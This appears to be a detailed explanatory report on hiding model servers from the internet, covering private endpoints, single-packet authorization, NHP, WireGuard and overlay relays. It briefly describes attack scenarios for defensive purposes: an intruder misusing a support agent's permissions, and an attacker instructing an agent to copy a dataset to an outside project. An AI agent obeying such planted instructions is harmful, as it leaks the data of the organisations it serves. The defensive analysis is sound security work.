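An application can't reach a model over loopback if the two run on different machines. Suppose a company has a public chat application on one rented machine and Ollama on another. It can put both in a virtual network, a part of the cloud provider's network that only the company uses, with its own private addresses. The application has a public address and a private one, 10.0.1.10, while the model server has only a private address, 10.0.2.20. A firewall rule lets the application connect to port 11434 on the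 model server and blocks all other connections to it. Customers can send prompts through the chat application, but they can't connect directly to Ollama to copy or replace its models.

Cloud networks are divided into subnets, and a subnet's routing table largely determines whether it is private. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a public subnet has a route to an internet gateway, which carries traffic in both directions for machines with public addresses. A private subnet has no such route. If someone mistakenly attaches a public address to a machine there, strangers still can't complete a connection because the machine's replies have no working route back.

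The model server may still need to download models and updates. A NAT gateway allows this through address translation, as a home router does, without letting strangers connect to the server. IPv6 traffic needs its own firewall or gateway rules.

The outgoing route also allows the test downloads that strangers have run on open Ollama servers. Cornelißen recommends limiting outgoing connections to the download sites the server needs, so that these downloads fail even if someone gets in.

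Staff also need a way into the private network. Microsoft lists several options for its own hosted AI service. A virtual private network (VPN) can connect individual laptops or an entire office through an encrypted tunnel, and a dedicated line called ExpressRoute avoids the public internet. Staff can also work through a browser on a jump box, a virtual machine already inside the network. A VPN gateway normally has a public address, so it is exposed in place of the model server, but it is designed to handle connections from unknown users.

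### Private endpoints for hosted models

A company that rents a model from a cloud provider has no model server to move, because the model runs on the provider's machines. Customers normally call it at a public address. AWS describes its default service endpoints as public interfaces, which a customer's private network can reach only through an internet gateway. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has a similar default. Journey of the Geek's *Microsoft Foundry* explains that each service gets a public name and accepts internet connections unless the owner changes a setting.

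A private endpoint lets the customer's machines reach a hosted service without going over the internet. The provider creates a network interface with a private address in the customer's subnet, and uses its internal network to carry traffic from that address to the service. AWS notes in its instructions for Bedrock, its hosted-model service, that machines using such an endpoint don't need public addresses, an internet gateway or address translation. The customer can therefore remove the application's route to the internet, so that an intruder on the application's machine has no direct way to send data out.

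Some of the other supposed benefits are smaller. Adding a private endpoint for Bedrock changes the route of model traffic, which is already encrypted. It restricts access only if the team also writes a policy that says who may use the endpoint. The blog Barking Iguana poses an exam question in which a security lead adds such an endpoint and credits it with both encrypting traffic and restricting access. Traffic to a public address also does not always cross the public internet. Google Cloud's *About accessing the Vertex AI API* states that traffic from machines in its cloud to the API's public addresses stays on Google's network.

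### One request, step by step

For example, a company's application on Azure sends a prompt to a hosted OpenAI model. The company has created a private endpoint with the address 10.0.3.5 and switched off public access to the model.

1. **Name lookup.** The application looks up the ordinary name of the company's Azure OpenAI resource. When the company created the private endpoint, Azure turned this name into an alias for another name, in a subdomain that begins with "privatelink". The virtual network is linked to a private DNS zone, a set of name records that only machines on linked networks can use. This zone gives the address as 10.0.3.5.
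2. **Connection to the private address.** The application opens an encrypted connection to port 443 at 10.0.3.5. It is still using the service's ordinary name, so the service's certificate matches and the company doesn't have to change its code.
3. **The provider's network.** The address belongs to the network interface that Azure placed in the company's subnet. Azure carries the packets from there to the service over its own backbone.
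4. **Identity check.** The service checks the credentials that came with the request. These can be an API key or a short-lived token tied to the application's managed identity, an account that Azure maintains for the application. In a Microsoft community article on this design, kirankumar_manchiwar04 (2026), in *Enhancing Enterprise AI Deployments with Zero Trust Networking*, recommends the managed identity, which spares the company from storing a key that someone could steal.
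5. **Reply.** The model generates its answer, and the service returns it over the same connection.

Someone outside the network who looks up the same name gets a public address for the service and can tell from the alias that the company has a private endpoint. The resource is therefore still discoverable. But Azure refuses requests that arrive over the public route, so a stolen API key doesn't work from outside the network.

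The sequence is much the same on AWS, with one more check. AWS's *Use Amazon Web Services PrivateLink to set up private access* describes a program that receives a prompt, adds product information from a private database and calls Bedrock. The call goes through the private endpoint, where AWS checks it against an endpoint policy before passing it to the model service. The customer can test the set-up by changing the policy to deny access; if calls still succeed, they must be taking another route.

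### How the three large providers differ

AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer private endpoints, but they have different ways of closing the public route.

On Azure, each customer's resource has its own name and its own setting for public network access. The owner can disable public access, allow it from selected IP addresses or leave it open to all networks. Owners can also exempt certain trusted Azure services, including Azure AI Search and Azure Machine Learning, which then have to prove their identity. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, the setting applies to a whole account, so one change covers all its projects.

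Bedrock has a public name for each region, which all customers there share. AWS's instructions for private endpoints don't include a way to turn the public one off, and a single customer couldn't turn off an address that everyone else uses. A customer can instead write permission rules for its own accounts that reject any request that didn't come through its private endpoint. The public address stays reachable, but the company's credentials don't work there.

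Bedrock also has separate private endpoints for running models, managing them, and building and running agents. If a company creates only the endpoint for running models, its agent traffic takes the same route as before. Private access can take time to reach newer features. AWS (2026) extended it to Bedrock's OpenAI-compatible interface in February 2026.

Google calls its hosted-model service Vertex AI in much of its documentation, but *Securing the Agentic Era* (Dooskin, 2026) reports that the service became part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026. Customers share its public names, as on Bedrock, and each request specifies the customer's project. A customer can create a private endpoint at an internal address of its choice. To close the public route, the customer needs a separate product, VPC Service Controls, which puts a perimeter around a set of projects and checks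 requests that cross it. *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (Bhangale, 2026) reports that putting the platform inside a perimeter now automatically blocks all public internet access to it. The customer can then make exceptions, such as for a known range of public addresses (Google Cloud, *Allow public endpoint access to protected resources*).

| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure OpenAI and Foundry | Google Vertex AI |
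|---|---|---|---|
| Public name | Shared by all customers in a region | Separate for each resource | Shared, either regional or global |
| Private route | PrivateLink interface endpoint | Private endpoint | Private Service Connect endpoint |
| Name the application uses | The usual one if private DNS is on, otherwise the endpoint's own | The usual one | The usual one or one the customer assigns, depending on its DNS |
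| How to close the public route | Permission rules that require the private endpoint | Set public network access to "Disabled" | Put the service inside a VPC Service Controls perimeter |

With all three, the provider's public front end stays online after the customer closes the public route, so a scanner can still find it and the provider has to keep it secure. But requests for the customer's models fail if they come from outside its private network. This hides less than a private Ollama server does, but it deals with the main risk to a hosted model, which is that someone obtains a key and runs up a bill.

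### Leaving the public endpoint on

A common mistake is to add a private endpoint without disabling public access. On Azure, the two settings are independent. Microsoft warns that enabling public access leaves existing private endpoints in place, and that removing a private endpoint doesn't make a project public. A resource can therefore have both routes open at once, and its owner may believe it is private while it still accepts requests from any address if they include a valid key.

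The usual checks don't catch this mistake. Microsoft tells customers to confirm that Azure has approved the endpoint, that the service's name resolves to a private address from inside the network, and that port 443 answers there. All three checks succeed whether the public route is open or closed. To find the mistake, the owner has to send a request from outside the network, and should include a valid key because a request without one fails either way.

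An open public route can also hide other faults. As kirankumar_manchiwar04 notes, the application's traffic goes to the public endpoint if the private DNS records are missing or wrong. If that endpoint accepts the traffic, the application keeps working and nobody has a reason to investigate. With public access off, the same fault stops the application, so it is hard to miss.

On AWS, the equivalent mistake is to rely on an endpoint policy alone. The policy covers only requests that pass through the endpoint. Someone who has stolen the application's credentials can bypass the policy by calling Bedrock's public address, unless the permissions attached to those credentials require the private route.

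An owner who has disabled public access to a model may still have several public services connected to it. For an older kind of Foundry project, Microsoft tells owners to disable public access on both the project's hub and its default resources. An AI gateway created in Microsoft's portal for a private Foundry resource is public, and the owner has to isolate it separately. Some features don't yet work in a fully private set-up. Agents that Foundry hosts need a container registry (a store for the software they run) with public access enabled, and the web search tools send their queries over the public internet.

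### When the caller is already inside

The main objection to private networks is that they don't stop callers who are already inside, such as an intruder on an employee's laptop. Outsiders can also sometimes get a browser or server inside the network to make requests for them. The danger is that owners who trust the network may feel less need for passwords and updates.

Default settings often leave this problem unsolved. AWS states that the standard policy on a Bedrock endpoint allows full access to the service. Its sample custom policy permits only requests to run models, but it still covers every model and every identity. Callers need valid AWS credentials with permission to use Bedrock, but neither policy adds any restriction on who can use the endpoint.

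The agencies' guidance on AI agents illustrates how an intrusion can spread with a hypothetical scenario in which every step happens after the attacker is already inside. A company has an agent that handles support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent. Because the agent checked its permissions only when it started, the attacker can use it for sensitive account functions. The network is poorly segmented, so the attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

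Supporters of private networks answer that an operator can divide an internal network into segments and allow only the connections that each one needs. In the Ollama example, the firewall admits only the chat application at 10.0.1.10, so an intruder on a laptop inside the company network would have to take over the application's machine before connecting to the model server. On AWS, the operator can apply similar firewall rules to the private endpoint.

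Google Cloud's *Allow access to protected resources from private endpoint* applies this to hosted models. It describes separate high-trust and low-trust perimeters, and the private address of a caller's subnet determines which one the caller can enter. A team testing an experimental agent can then have its own access to a model without being able to reach the projects that handle sensitive data.

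Endpoint policies add a check on identity. An AWS policy specifies who can make a request, what they can do and which resources they can use. A company can write one that lets a single application run a single model. The endpoint then rejects an employee's request for a different model, even if the employee can connect to the endpoint. Google has extended such rules to AI agents. Bhangale describes perimeter rules that identify individual agents and distinguish between the tools they use, so that an agent can read email but not send it.

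Policies can also depend on where data is going. In one of Bhangale's examples, an attacker tells an agent to copy a company's dataset to an outside project. To a firewall, the copy looks like ordinary encrypted traffic to Google's database service, and the agent's account has permission to read the data. The perimeter blocks the copy because the destination is outside it. Bhangale works for Google, which sells the product, but the example shows how a network boundary can stop a request that an identity check alone would allow.

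These replies work better for hosted models than for self-hosted ones. Ollama has no built-in policies that distinguish between callers, so an operator who wants them has to put a proxy with a login in front of it. Neither segmentation nor an endpoint policy does much to stop an intruder who controls the application's machine, because requests from there have the right address and can carry the right credentials.

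The agencies that favour less exposure don't treat a private network as sufficient on its own. In their guidance on agents, they recommend overlapping controls and say that every connection between agents and the services they use should be authenticated, with both sides presenting certificates. An operator who follows this guidance would check identity on every request inside the private network, much as supporters of publicly reachable gateways would at the edge.

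## The case for answering only after a signed packet

A private network hides a model server by removing its public address. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, and the open-source project OpenNHP propose instead that the server keep its address but not respond until a caller has proved who they are. Supporters call this "authenticate before connect" because a stranger cannot open a connection.

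The Cloud Security Alliance's *Stealth Mode SDP for Zero Trust Network Infrastructure* (2026) traces the problem to the internet's basic protocols, which let any machine connect to any listening service. TLS encryption doesn't change this, because it starts only after the server has accepted a connection. *Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let strangers read parts of a server's memory without logging in.

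The alliance argues that AI has made this old weakness urgent. An AI-driven system can probe millions of targets around the clock and adapt its attack to each one, so a defender who waits for an alert may be too late. The alliance sums this up as "visibility is vulnerability", and Chen likens the internet to a dark forest, where anything that can be seen becomes a target. The alliance also cites Oracle's E-Business Suite. From August 2025, attackers used a previously unknown flaw in the software to steal data from exposed installations, including one at Harvard University. No patch existed at first, but the attackers could not have connected to an installation that answered only after a valid signed packet.

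AI adds little to scanning, since ZMap could already cover IPv4 in 44 minutes in 2013. The argument for hiding services depends more on what happens after a scanner finds one, and on evidence that AI shortens the time between learning of a flaw and exploiting it. The alliance accepts that hiding does not restrain a caller who has already gained access. Chen lists insiders and compromised devices with valid credentials among the remaining threats.

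### Port knocking

Both documents describe three generations of the technique. The oldest is port knocking, in which the secret is a sequence of port numbers. A client might try to connect to ports 7000, 8000 and 9000 in that order. The firewall drops all three attempts, but a program on the server detects the pattern and opens the real port to the address they came from. There are 65,536³, or about 280 trillion, possible sequences of three ports, so guessing is impractical.

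The weakness is that the port numbers travel unencrypted. Anyone who can watch the traffic, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can copy the sequence and send it again later, and the server can't tell the copy from the original. This is called a replay attack.

### Single-packet authorization

Single-packet authorization (SPA) replaces the sequence with one encrypted packet. A common program for it is fwknop. The *fwknop Quick Start* guide uses it to hide an SSH login, but it can protect a model server's port in the same way:

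1. The operator generates two secret keys, one for encryption and one for authentication, and puts copies on the client and the server.
2. The server's firewall drops all new connections to the protected port.
3. The client writes a short message containing the time, a random one-time value, its address and the port it wants. It encrypts the message, uses the second key to compute an authentication code (an HMAC) over the result, and sends everything in one packet.
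4. The server recomputes the code and ignores the packet if the two don't match. If they do, it decrypts the message and checks the time and the one-time value.
5. The server adds a firewall rule that lets the client's address connect to the port, and removes the rule after a set time.

The packet is only loosely "signed", because the server holds the same key and could have produced the same authentication code. Arch Linux's *FWKNOP(8)*, the client's manual page, describes the order as encrypt-then-authenticate. This lets the server discard a forgery without decrypting it.

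The server can receive this packet even though its firewall drops everything. According to Rash's *Frequently Asked Questions*, fwknop's server program passively monitors network traffic, so there is no server to connect to in the usual sense. It reads copies of packets before the firewall discards the originals. Neither Shodan nor the scanning tool Nmap can scan for services hidden this way, according to Arch Linux's *FWKNOPD(8)*. Critics call the approach security through obscurity, although it uses a publicly known method and relies on a secret key.

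If Ollama runs in Docker with a published port, the firewall rule also has to cover the traffic that Docker forwards, or the model stays open to everyone.

### How a copied packet can still work

An eavesdropper can't read or alter an SPA packet but can record it and send it again. To block these replays, the server rejects packets with old timestamps and stores the one-time values of recent packets so that it can reject repeats. Without the timestamp, it would have to store every value it had ever received.

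The time limit is a compromise. For NHP, the successor to SPA, Chen recommends accepting a difference of 60 seconds between the two clocks, while the Cloud Security Alliance gives five minutes as an example. With the shorter limit, a laptop whose clock is two minutes slow can't get in, and its user gets no explanation because the server doesn't answer packets it rejects.

A server carelessly set up to admit whatever address the packet appears to come from, ignoring the address in the encrypted message, leaves another gap. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network as the client could intercept the packet, stop it from arriving and send it from a different connection. The server would accept the packet because its one-time value had not been used, and would open the port to the attacker. Checking the encrypted address prevents this, but the client then has to know its own public address.

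SPA also gives the client no confirmation. If nothing happens, the packet may have been lost, the key may be wrong or the clock may be off, so the client has to keep trying to connect. The ZMap team's estimate for single probes suggests that no more than about one SPA packet in fifty would be lost on a typical route.

### A model port that opens for 30 seconds

Suppose a company runs Ollama on a rented machine at 203.0.113.20, and the firewall drops all incoming connections. An employee wants to use the model from the office, which has the public address 198.51.100.7. The employee's laptop sends an SPA packet, and the server opens port 11434 to 198.51.100.7 for 30 seconds.

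| Who tries port 11434 | Before the packet | During the 30 seconds | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner elsewhere on the internet | No reply | No reply | No reply |
| The employee's laptop | No reply | Connects | Existing connection continues; new attempts get no reply |
| Another device in the office | No reply | Connects | Existing connection continues; new attempts get no reply |

The address looks empty to the scanner throughout. Even a scan during the 30 seconds gets no reply, because the rule admits only packets from the office.

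The employee doesn't lose the connection when the time runs out, because most firewalls keep track of existing connections. *Five-Layers SDP-Based Hierarchical Security Paradigm for Multi-access Edge Computing* (Singh, Bello and colleagues, 2020) describes software that deletes the rule at the end of the period but leaves the connection open. A long answer from the model can therefore finish. However, an application that opens a new connection for every prompt has to send a new SPA packet whenever the port has closed.

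Address translation lets the other office device in, because packets from the employee's laptop and a visitor's phone both reach the server from 198.51.100.7. The same happens in hotels, on many mobile networks and behind a shared VPN exit. If Ollama has no login, anyone at that address can then use the model.

Opening the port for only thirty seconds offers limited protection against malware on a colleague's laptop, which could try the port every few seconds until it opened. If employees open the port 100 times a day, it is open for up to 50 minutes in total. Once connected, the malware can also keep its connection going after the port closes.

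The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges this weakness and suggests having the client present a token to the protected service, or using IPv6, which normally gives each device its own address. Putting a login in front of Ollama would also work. In each case, something other than the firewall has to tell callers apart.

### Controllers, gateways and mutual TLS

The Cloud Security Alliance developed the software-defined perimeter (SDP), which combines SPA with this kind of second check. The alliance's draft architecture guide, *Software-Defined Perimeter* (2025), describes SDP as identity-based access control that makes resources invisible to unauthorised users.

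An SDP has a controller that decides who may connect to what, and a gateway that stands in front of the protected services. In the version Singh and colleagues used, the client first sends an SPA packet to the controller, which checks the client's certificate and tells the gateway which services to allow. The client then sends another SPA packet to the gateway, which opens its firewall for a limited time. The client and gateway then set up an encrypted connection using mutual TLS.

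In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate, while in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. In the office example, the visitor's phone could still open a connection to the gateway during the 30 seconds, but the gateway would reject the phone before it reached Ollama because it has no valid certificate. The phone could still exploit a flaw in the gateway's TLS code, but only from behind the admitted address and while the port was open.

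Singh and colleagues describe two more layers. The system validates the client's device, in case someone has stolen its keys, and it forces applications to communicate only through the encrypted connection. Neither helps if an intruder controls a valid device and the approved application on it.

### The NHP exchange

In a typical SPA setup, the machine that checks the packet also opens the firewall. The Network-infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP) splits these jobs between an NHP-Server, which authenticates callers, and an access controller, which sits near the protected service and drops all traffic by default. Software called an agent runs on the caller's device.

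| Message | From and to | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|
| NHP-KNK (knock) | Agent to NHP-Server | Who is calling, from which device, and what they want to reach |
| Authorisation query | NHP-Server to the organisation's identity system | That this user is asking for this service |
| Authorisation reply | Identity system to NHP-Server | Whether to allow it and, if so, the service's real address and port |
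| NHP-AOP (operation) | NHP-Server to access controller | Which address to admit, to which service, and for how long |
| NHP-ART (result) | Access controller to NHP-Server | Whether access is open, and for how long |
| NHP-ACK (acknowledgement) | NHP-Server to agent | Where to connect and when access ends |
| NHP-ACC (access) | Agent to access controller | That the caller holds the token for this session |

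The caller can then connect to the service. Every exchange in Chen's version includes the final message, while the Cloud Security Alliance's version includes it only when the access controller has opened a temporary port. When the allowed time runs out, the access controller goes back to dropping everything, and the agent has to knock again.

For a model server, the agent might ask for "company-llm" without knowing its address. The address doesn't have to appear in public DNS, which closes one of the leaks that expose servers on private networks. The NHP-ACK message also solves SPA's lack of feedback, because the agent knows when it can connect. A caller who fails authentication gets no reply. (The message does have a field for error codes, which is presumably for callers with valid keys who ask for something they aren't allowed to use.)

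Because the NHP-Server is separate from the model server, a flood of false knocks uses up the NHP-Server's computing power rather than the model server's, and an operator can add more NHP-Servers as the number of users grows. Someone who finds the NHP-Server doesn't learn where the models are. But an intruder who takes it over could open access to all the models, so the alliance recommends running it in a hardened, isolated environment. The alliance also lists operating burdens such as managing keys and keeping spare servers.

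NHP does not remove the shared-address problem. The NHP-AOP message identifies the caller by source address, and the alliance warns that this can admit a whole group behind one router. Chen recommends a default session of four hours, compared with the 30-second window in the Ollama example. A token check helps only if the access controller applies it to each new connection instead of opening the port to the caller's address.

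### Does the NHP-Server stay silent?

The NHP-Server has to be somewhere callers can find it, so its own behaviour towards strangers matters. NHP encrypts its messages with the Noise Protocol Framework, a set of recipes for exchanging keys. The recipe that both documents recommend for most deployments, called XX, has three steps:

1. The caller sends a temporary public key that carries no identity.
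2. The server replies with a temporary key of its own and its encrypted identity.
3. The caller sends its encrypted identity.

The server therefore replies before it has verified the sender's identity. If it followed this procedure literally, a scanner that sent a well-formed first message would get a reply and so detect the NHP-Server, though the models would stay hidden.

OpenNHP's software avoids this by using a different recipe, called K. The caller proves its identity in a single message, which the server can check before replying. However, someone who records knocks and later steals the server's long-term private key can decrypt them. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that K gives up some forward secrecy, the protection of past messages if keys later leak, and hides callers' identities less well.

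NHP packets are also easier to recognise than the alliance suggests. To disguise a packet's type and length, the sender combines them with a random number, but it sends that number unencrypted at the start of the same packet, so anyone who knows the format can reverse the disguise. The header also contains an unencrypted version number and four bytes that are always zero. A network operator who can see the traffic could identify the people using NHP and the servers they contact, though this doesn't help a remote scanner.

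### Status of the draft

Chen's NHP specification is an Internet-Draft, not an internet standard. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body that develops internet standards. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew or replace them.

| Version | Status |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Expired in April 2026 |
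| 1 January 2026 | Replaced by the April version |
| 23 April 2026 | Due to expire on 25 October 2026 |

The IETF's *Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP)* (2025) is the oldest of these. No successor to the April version has been found, so it has probably expired too. It was an individual submission that no IETF working group had adopted, and Chen intended it as informational, so it would not have become a standard even if the IETF had published it.

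LayerV's *OpenNHP*, written by a co-author of the alliance's paper, nevertheless calls the January draft "a recognized internet standard". Discussion at the IETF is at an early stage. In April 2026, the IETF created a mailing list, not attached to a working group, for zero-trust control protocols. The list's archive (IETF, 2026) shows 15 messages from that month, many about what the group's charter should cover.

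The specification is also unsettled. The alliance's paper and Chen's April draft describe incompatible packets, so software based on one would not work with software based on the other. The alliance gives a standard header length of 160 bytes and Chen gives 32, although the fields in Chen's header add up to only 28. Message type 16 is a request to end a session in the alliance's version and a log upload in Chen's.

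Descriptions of the software also differ on whether it is ready for use. In February 2026, the alliance described OpenNHP 0.6.0 as an early-stage reference implementation, suitable for demonstrations and initial integrations but still being developed towards "production-ready stability". Two months later, Chen's draft listed "full production support" for Linux. An operator considering NHP for a model server would be wise to rely on the more cautious description.

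### WireGuard as an established alternative

WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol that is part of the Linux kernel, also doesn't reply to unknown clients. The client has to know the server's public key in advance, and its first packet contains its encrypted identity, a timestamp, and proof that it holds the right private key. If the server doesn't recognise the client, it sends nothing back, so a scanner gets the same result as it would from a port that a firewall blocks.

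A small company could use WireGuard to hide its Ollama server. The company would give the machine a private address inside the VPN, make Ollama listen only on that address, and have the firewall drop everything from outside except packets for WireGuard's port. The firewall should drop packets silently, because if the closed ports send error messages, WireGuard's port will stand out by not replying.

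WireGuard avoids SPA's shared-address problem by encrypting and authenticating every packet after the handshake, whereas SPA authenticates one packet and then trusts the sender's address. A visitor's phone in the same office can't use the employee's connection because it doesn't have the keys. WireGuard also uses Noise, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out, but with a handshake pattern in which the caller proves its identity in the first message.

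NHP adds an access decision for each service. A WireGuard server recognises a device's key and the addresses assigned to it, but it doesn't check who is using the device, whether the device is up to date or which models the user may run. An organisation with many services and changing staff may want those checks. For a few people sharing one model server, WireGuard gives stronger protection than a bare SPA rule and has been used much more than NHP. SPA remains useful for older software that answers anyone who connects, including some VPN gateways.

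### Laboratory tests

The published tests of SDP are small, and people close to the technology ran them. Singh and colleagues used six physical machines and one Amazon cloud server to build a mobile network with an SDP gateway. They ran Nmap scans of ports 0 to 5500 with and without the SDP software.

| | Without SDP | With SDP |
|---|---|---|
| Open ports found | 1 (SSH) | 0 |
| Closed ports that replied | 5,500 | 0 |
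| Ports that gave no reply | 0 | 5,501 |
| Duration of the scan | 5.7 seconds | 111.8 seconds |
| Time for an authorised client to connect | 0.548 seconds | 0.555 seconds |

The gateway hid its ports, including the two that authorised clients used. But in both scans Nmap reported that the machine was up and printed the hardware address of its network card, which Nmap can obtain only from within the local network. The test therefore shows that SDP can hide services from other machines on the same network, but not that it can hide the machine. The scan took about 20 times as long because Nmap waits for replies. Missing replies would not slow an internet-wide scanner like ZMap, which sends its probes without waiting.

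The connection times are harder to interpret. SDP appears to add only 7 milliseconds, but the team measured extra work of about 45 milliseconds at the controller (45 in the table, 48 in the text) and 49 at the gateway. Their calculation predicted an increase of 119 milliseconds. The timings may have left out part of the exchange, or normal variation may have hidden the difference. Even 119 milliseconds would be a minor delay for someone waiting for a language model's answer.

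Singh and colleagues also flooded the gateway with connection requests for 60 seconds, in three trials. The gateway dropped all of them, and the authorised client's traffic was not affected. The gateway's processor use peaked at about 40%, compared with 100% or more without SDP. The flood came from one machine, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker sent enough traffic to fill the network link. A firewall can't stop the link from filling, because it can only drop packets after they arrive.

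Abdelhay, Bello and Refaey (2023), in *Towards Zero-Trust 6GC*, compared SDP with OpenVPN, an older VPN program, on virtual machines. SDP took 3.26 seconds to start, compared with 2.95 for OpenVPN, and its gateway used more processor time and memory than the VPN server. Under a 30-second flood, repeated three times, SDP carried more traffic with less delay than OpenVPN.

Abdelhay and colleagues also scanned ports 0 to 999 once under each system. They found no open ports on the SDP gateway and an open SSH port on the VPN server, and took this as evidence that SDP was superior. But SSH is not part of OpenVPN, and an ordinary firewall rule would have closed the port. The scan therefore compared a machine that blocked all traffic by default with one that did not.

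Their Heartbleed test is more relevant to the alliance's argument. The SDP gateway was running a version of OpenSSL with the flaw, but the attack failed because the gateway refused the connection. Keeping attackers from reaching vulnerable code is the main benefit that supporters claim for hiding. The team ran OpenVPN with a newer version of OpenSSL without the flaw, so the test doesn't show which system is safer.

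Neither study is fully independent. Both used software from Waverley Labs, and Singh and colleagues thank three of its staff for their support, including Juanita Koilpillai, who co-wrote the alliance's SDP specification. Another co-author of the specification, Ahmed Refaey Hussein, is apparently the Ahmed Refaey who worked on both studies. Neither team tested replayed packets, callers behind a shared address, large numbers of users or a language model behind the gateway.

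A search of the research literature found no independent test of NHP. The available speed figures come from its developers and supporters. Chen reports that a typical exchange takes less than 10 milliseconds on a local network and that one server can handle thousands of sessions at once, but doesn't describe how this was measured. The Cloud Security Alliance claims that key operations are 50 to 100 times faster than in SPA. That comparison is with SPA systems that use RSA, a slower form of public-key encryption, so it doesn't apply to the shared-key version of SPA described above, which needs no public-key operations.

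## The case for accepting no inbound connections

A server that waits for signed packets must still receive packets from strangers and check which to ignore. Some security companies argue that the firewall should instead block every incoming connection permanently. The model server, or a small program beside it, connects out to a relay, and clients connect to the same relay. This creates an overlay network, a virtual network that runs over the ordinary internet and grants access by identity instead of address.

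Most people who make this case sell or maintain such products. According to NetFoundry's *Zero Trust AI Enclaves*, the inventors of OpenZiti, an open-source overlay network, founded the company, which now sells supported versions of the software. Zscaler sells Private Access, Tailscale sells private networks built on WireGuard, and Cloudflare offers Cloudflare Tunnel.

Griffiths (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Software-Defined Perimeter (SDP) Guide v3*, shares the Cloud Security Alliance's view that AI makes it riskier for a service to be reachable. Griffiths, who works for NetFoundry, also raises the practical problem of forgotten services. CISA's process for reducing exposure begins with a list of everything an organisation has online, and anything missing from the list stays open. A firewall that blocks all incoming connections also protects model servers the security team doesn't know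 about.

According to Tailscale, its chief executive, Avery Pennarun, told a conference in May 2025, "Don't put your private API servers on the public internet." Supporters of private networks would agree, but Zscaler's staff think a VPN lets people reach too much. *Zero Trust Connectivity for Private AI Apps/Models* (Menon and Brozek, 2026) describes data scientists who get VPN access to one model and can then reach the file shares and internal servers beside it. Segmentation can prevent this, but someone has to write the rules. In an overlay, a new user can reach nothing until a policy gives that user access to a specific service.

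### One connection, step by step

Suppose a company runs Ollama on a machine in its office, and an employee wants to use it from home.

1. **The connector dials out.** A connector, the small program beside Ollama, opens an encrypted connection to a relay on the internet. Each side checks the other's certificate, and the connection stays open.
2. **The overlay records the service.** The relay can now deliver traffic for a service called, say, "company-llm". OpenZiti's name for this record is a terminator.
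3. **The employee's laptop looks up the name.** In Zscaler's version, software on the laptop intercepts the lookup and supplies a made-up IP address. Ordinary programs can use this address, and the laptop never needs the server's real one.
4. **The laptop dials out too.** It connects to the relay and proves its identity with a certificate, usually along with the employee's normal company login. Zscaler also checks whether the device is managed and has current patches.
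5. **The overlay checks its policy.** A valid identity isn't enough, because a rule must also allow this employee to use this service.
6. **The relay joins the two connections.** The connector passes the prompt to Ollama at 127.0.0.1:11434, and the answer returns along the same path.

In the browser-based version of Zscaler's service, the connector closest to the application connects to the relay only after a user requests the application, according to Zscaler's *Understanding the ZPA Cloud Architecture*.

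The firewall can block every inbound connection because the prompt arrives as a reply on a connection opened from inside, and most firewalls admit such replies. The machine needs no public address or forwarded port, and Ollama can keep its safe default of listening only on loopback. A scanner that probes the office finds nothing to connect to. Accepting no inbound connections also avoids the shared-address problem of single-packet authorization, because no port ever opens in the firewall.

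If Ollama listens only on loopback, even colleagues in the office have to use the relay, which gives overlays an advantage over a private network that trusts everyone inside. But Zscaler lets customers put the connector on any machine that can reach the application. If the connector and Ollama run on separate machines, Ollama has to listen on the office network, and an intruder there can connect to it directly unless another firewall rule prevents it. Menon and Brozek's claim that the model is unreachable from the wider corporate network therefore depends on the customer's setup.

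### Who can read the prompts

Some relays that join two connections, including Cloudflare's, can read what passes between them. Cloudflare's *Default HTTP Privacy* states that the company ends TLS encryption in every data centre by default. This means that it decrypts each request there, then normally encrypts it again before sending it to the customer's server. Decryption lets Cloudflare check requests against the customer's security rules, but it also makes the company technically able to read prompts and answers.

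Zscaler's design is harder to classify. Zscaler describes all communication as encrypted end to end, but its *Understanding Double Encryption* qualifies this: the connection is encrypted on each side of the relay, but by default Zscaler adds no encryption while the traffic is in the relay's memory. Applications that use HTTPS have their own protection. Ollama normally uses plain HTTP, so its prompts would be readable there, although Zscaler says it never writes them to disk. Customers can turn on a second layer of encryption, which roughly doubles the load on the connector. Chat prompts are short, so few operators of a text model would notice the extra load.

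Other relays forward traffic they can't decrypt. OpenZiti encrypts data from the client to the server, and NetFoundry says only those two ends hold the keys. Tailscale's Funnel, which makes a local service available to the public, also leaves the encryption intact. Its relay reads only the website name at the start of the TLS connection, which it needs to choose the right device.

Funnel's users still have to trust Tailscale to some extent. Tailscale owns the domain that the names belong to, so it could obtain its own certificates for them and decrypt the traffic. Tailscale (2022) acknowledged this and pointed out that anyone can confirm that it hasn't by checking the public certificate logs, the same logs that reveal private names to scanners.

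Tailscale's private networks send traffic directly between devices, without a relay, when they can. Each device gives its public key to a coordination server and keeps its private key. Two devices first make contact through a relay, then try to set up a direct link. Each sends packets to the other's public address, so that each firewall treats the other device's packets as replies. Tailscale's *Is my traffic routed through your servers?* says that this works in most cases, and that otherwise the encrypted traffic continues through a relay. Tailscale can see which devices connect, but not the contents of their traffic.

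In the strictest design, the developer builds an identity library into the application itself. The program then sends and receives traffic through the overlay instead of opening a listening port. OpenZiti says there is no such port, "not even on localhost", so malware elsewhere on the model's machine can't simply connect to the program as it could to Ollama on loopback. The drawback is having to change the program's code. OpenZiti says many teams begin with a separate connector, which takes minutes to install.

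| Design | Can the relay's operator read prompts? | What a stranger may still find |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Tunnel with a public name | Yes | The name and Cloudflare's relay |
| Zscaler with default settings | Only if the application sends them unencrypted | Zscaler's relays |
| Tailscale Funnel | Not as designed | The name and Tailscale's relay |
| Direct Tailscale link | No | Machine names, if they have public certificates |
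| OpenZiti, with a connector or a library | No | OpenZiti's routers |

The certificates in the fourth row are optional, and Tailscale's *Enabling HTTPS* warns customers that they put machine names in the public logs.

### An earlier design: Tor onion services

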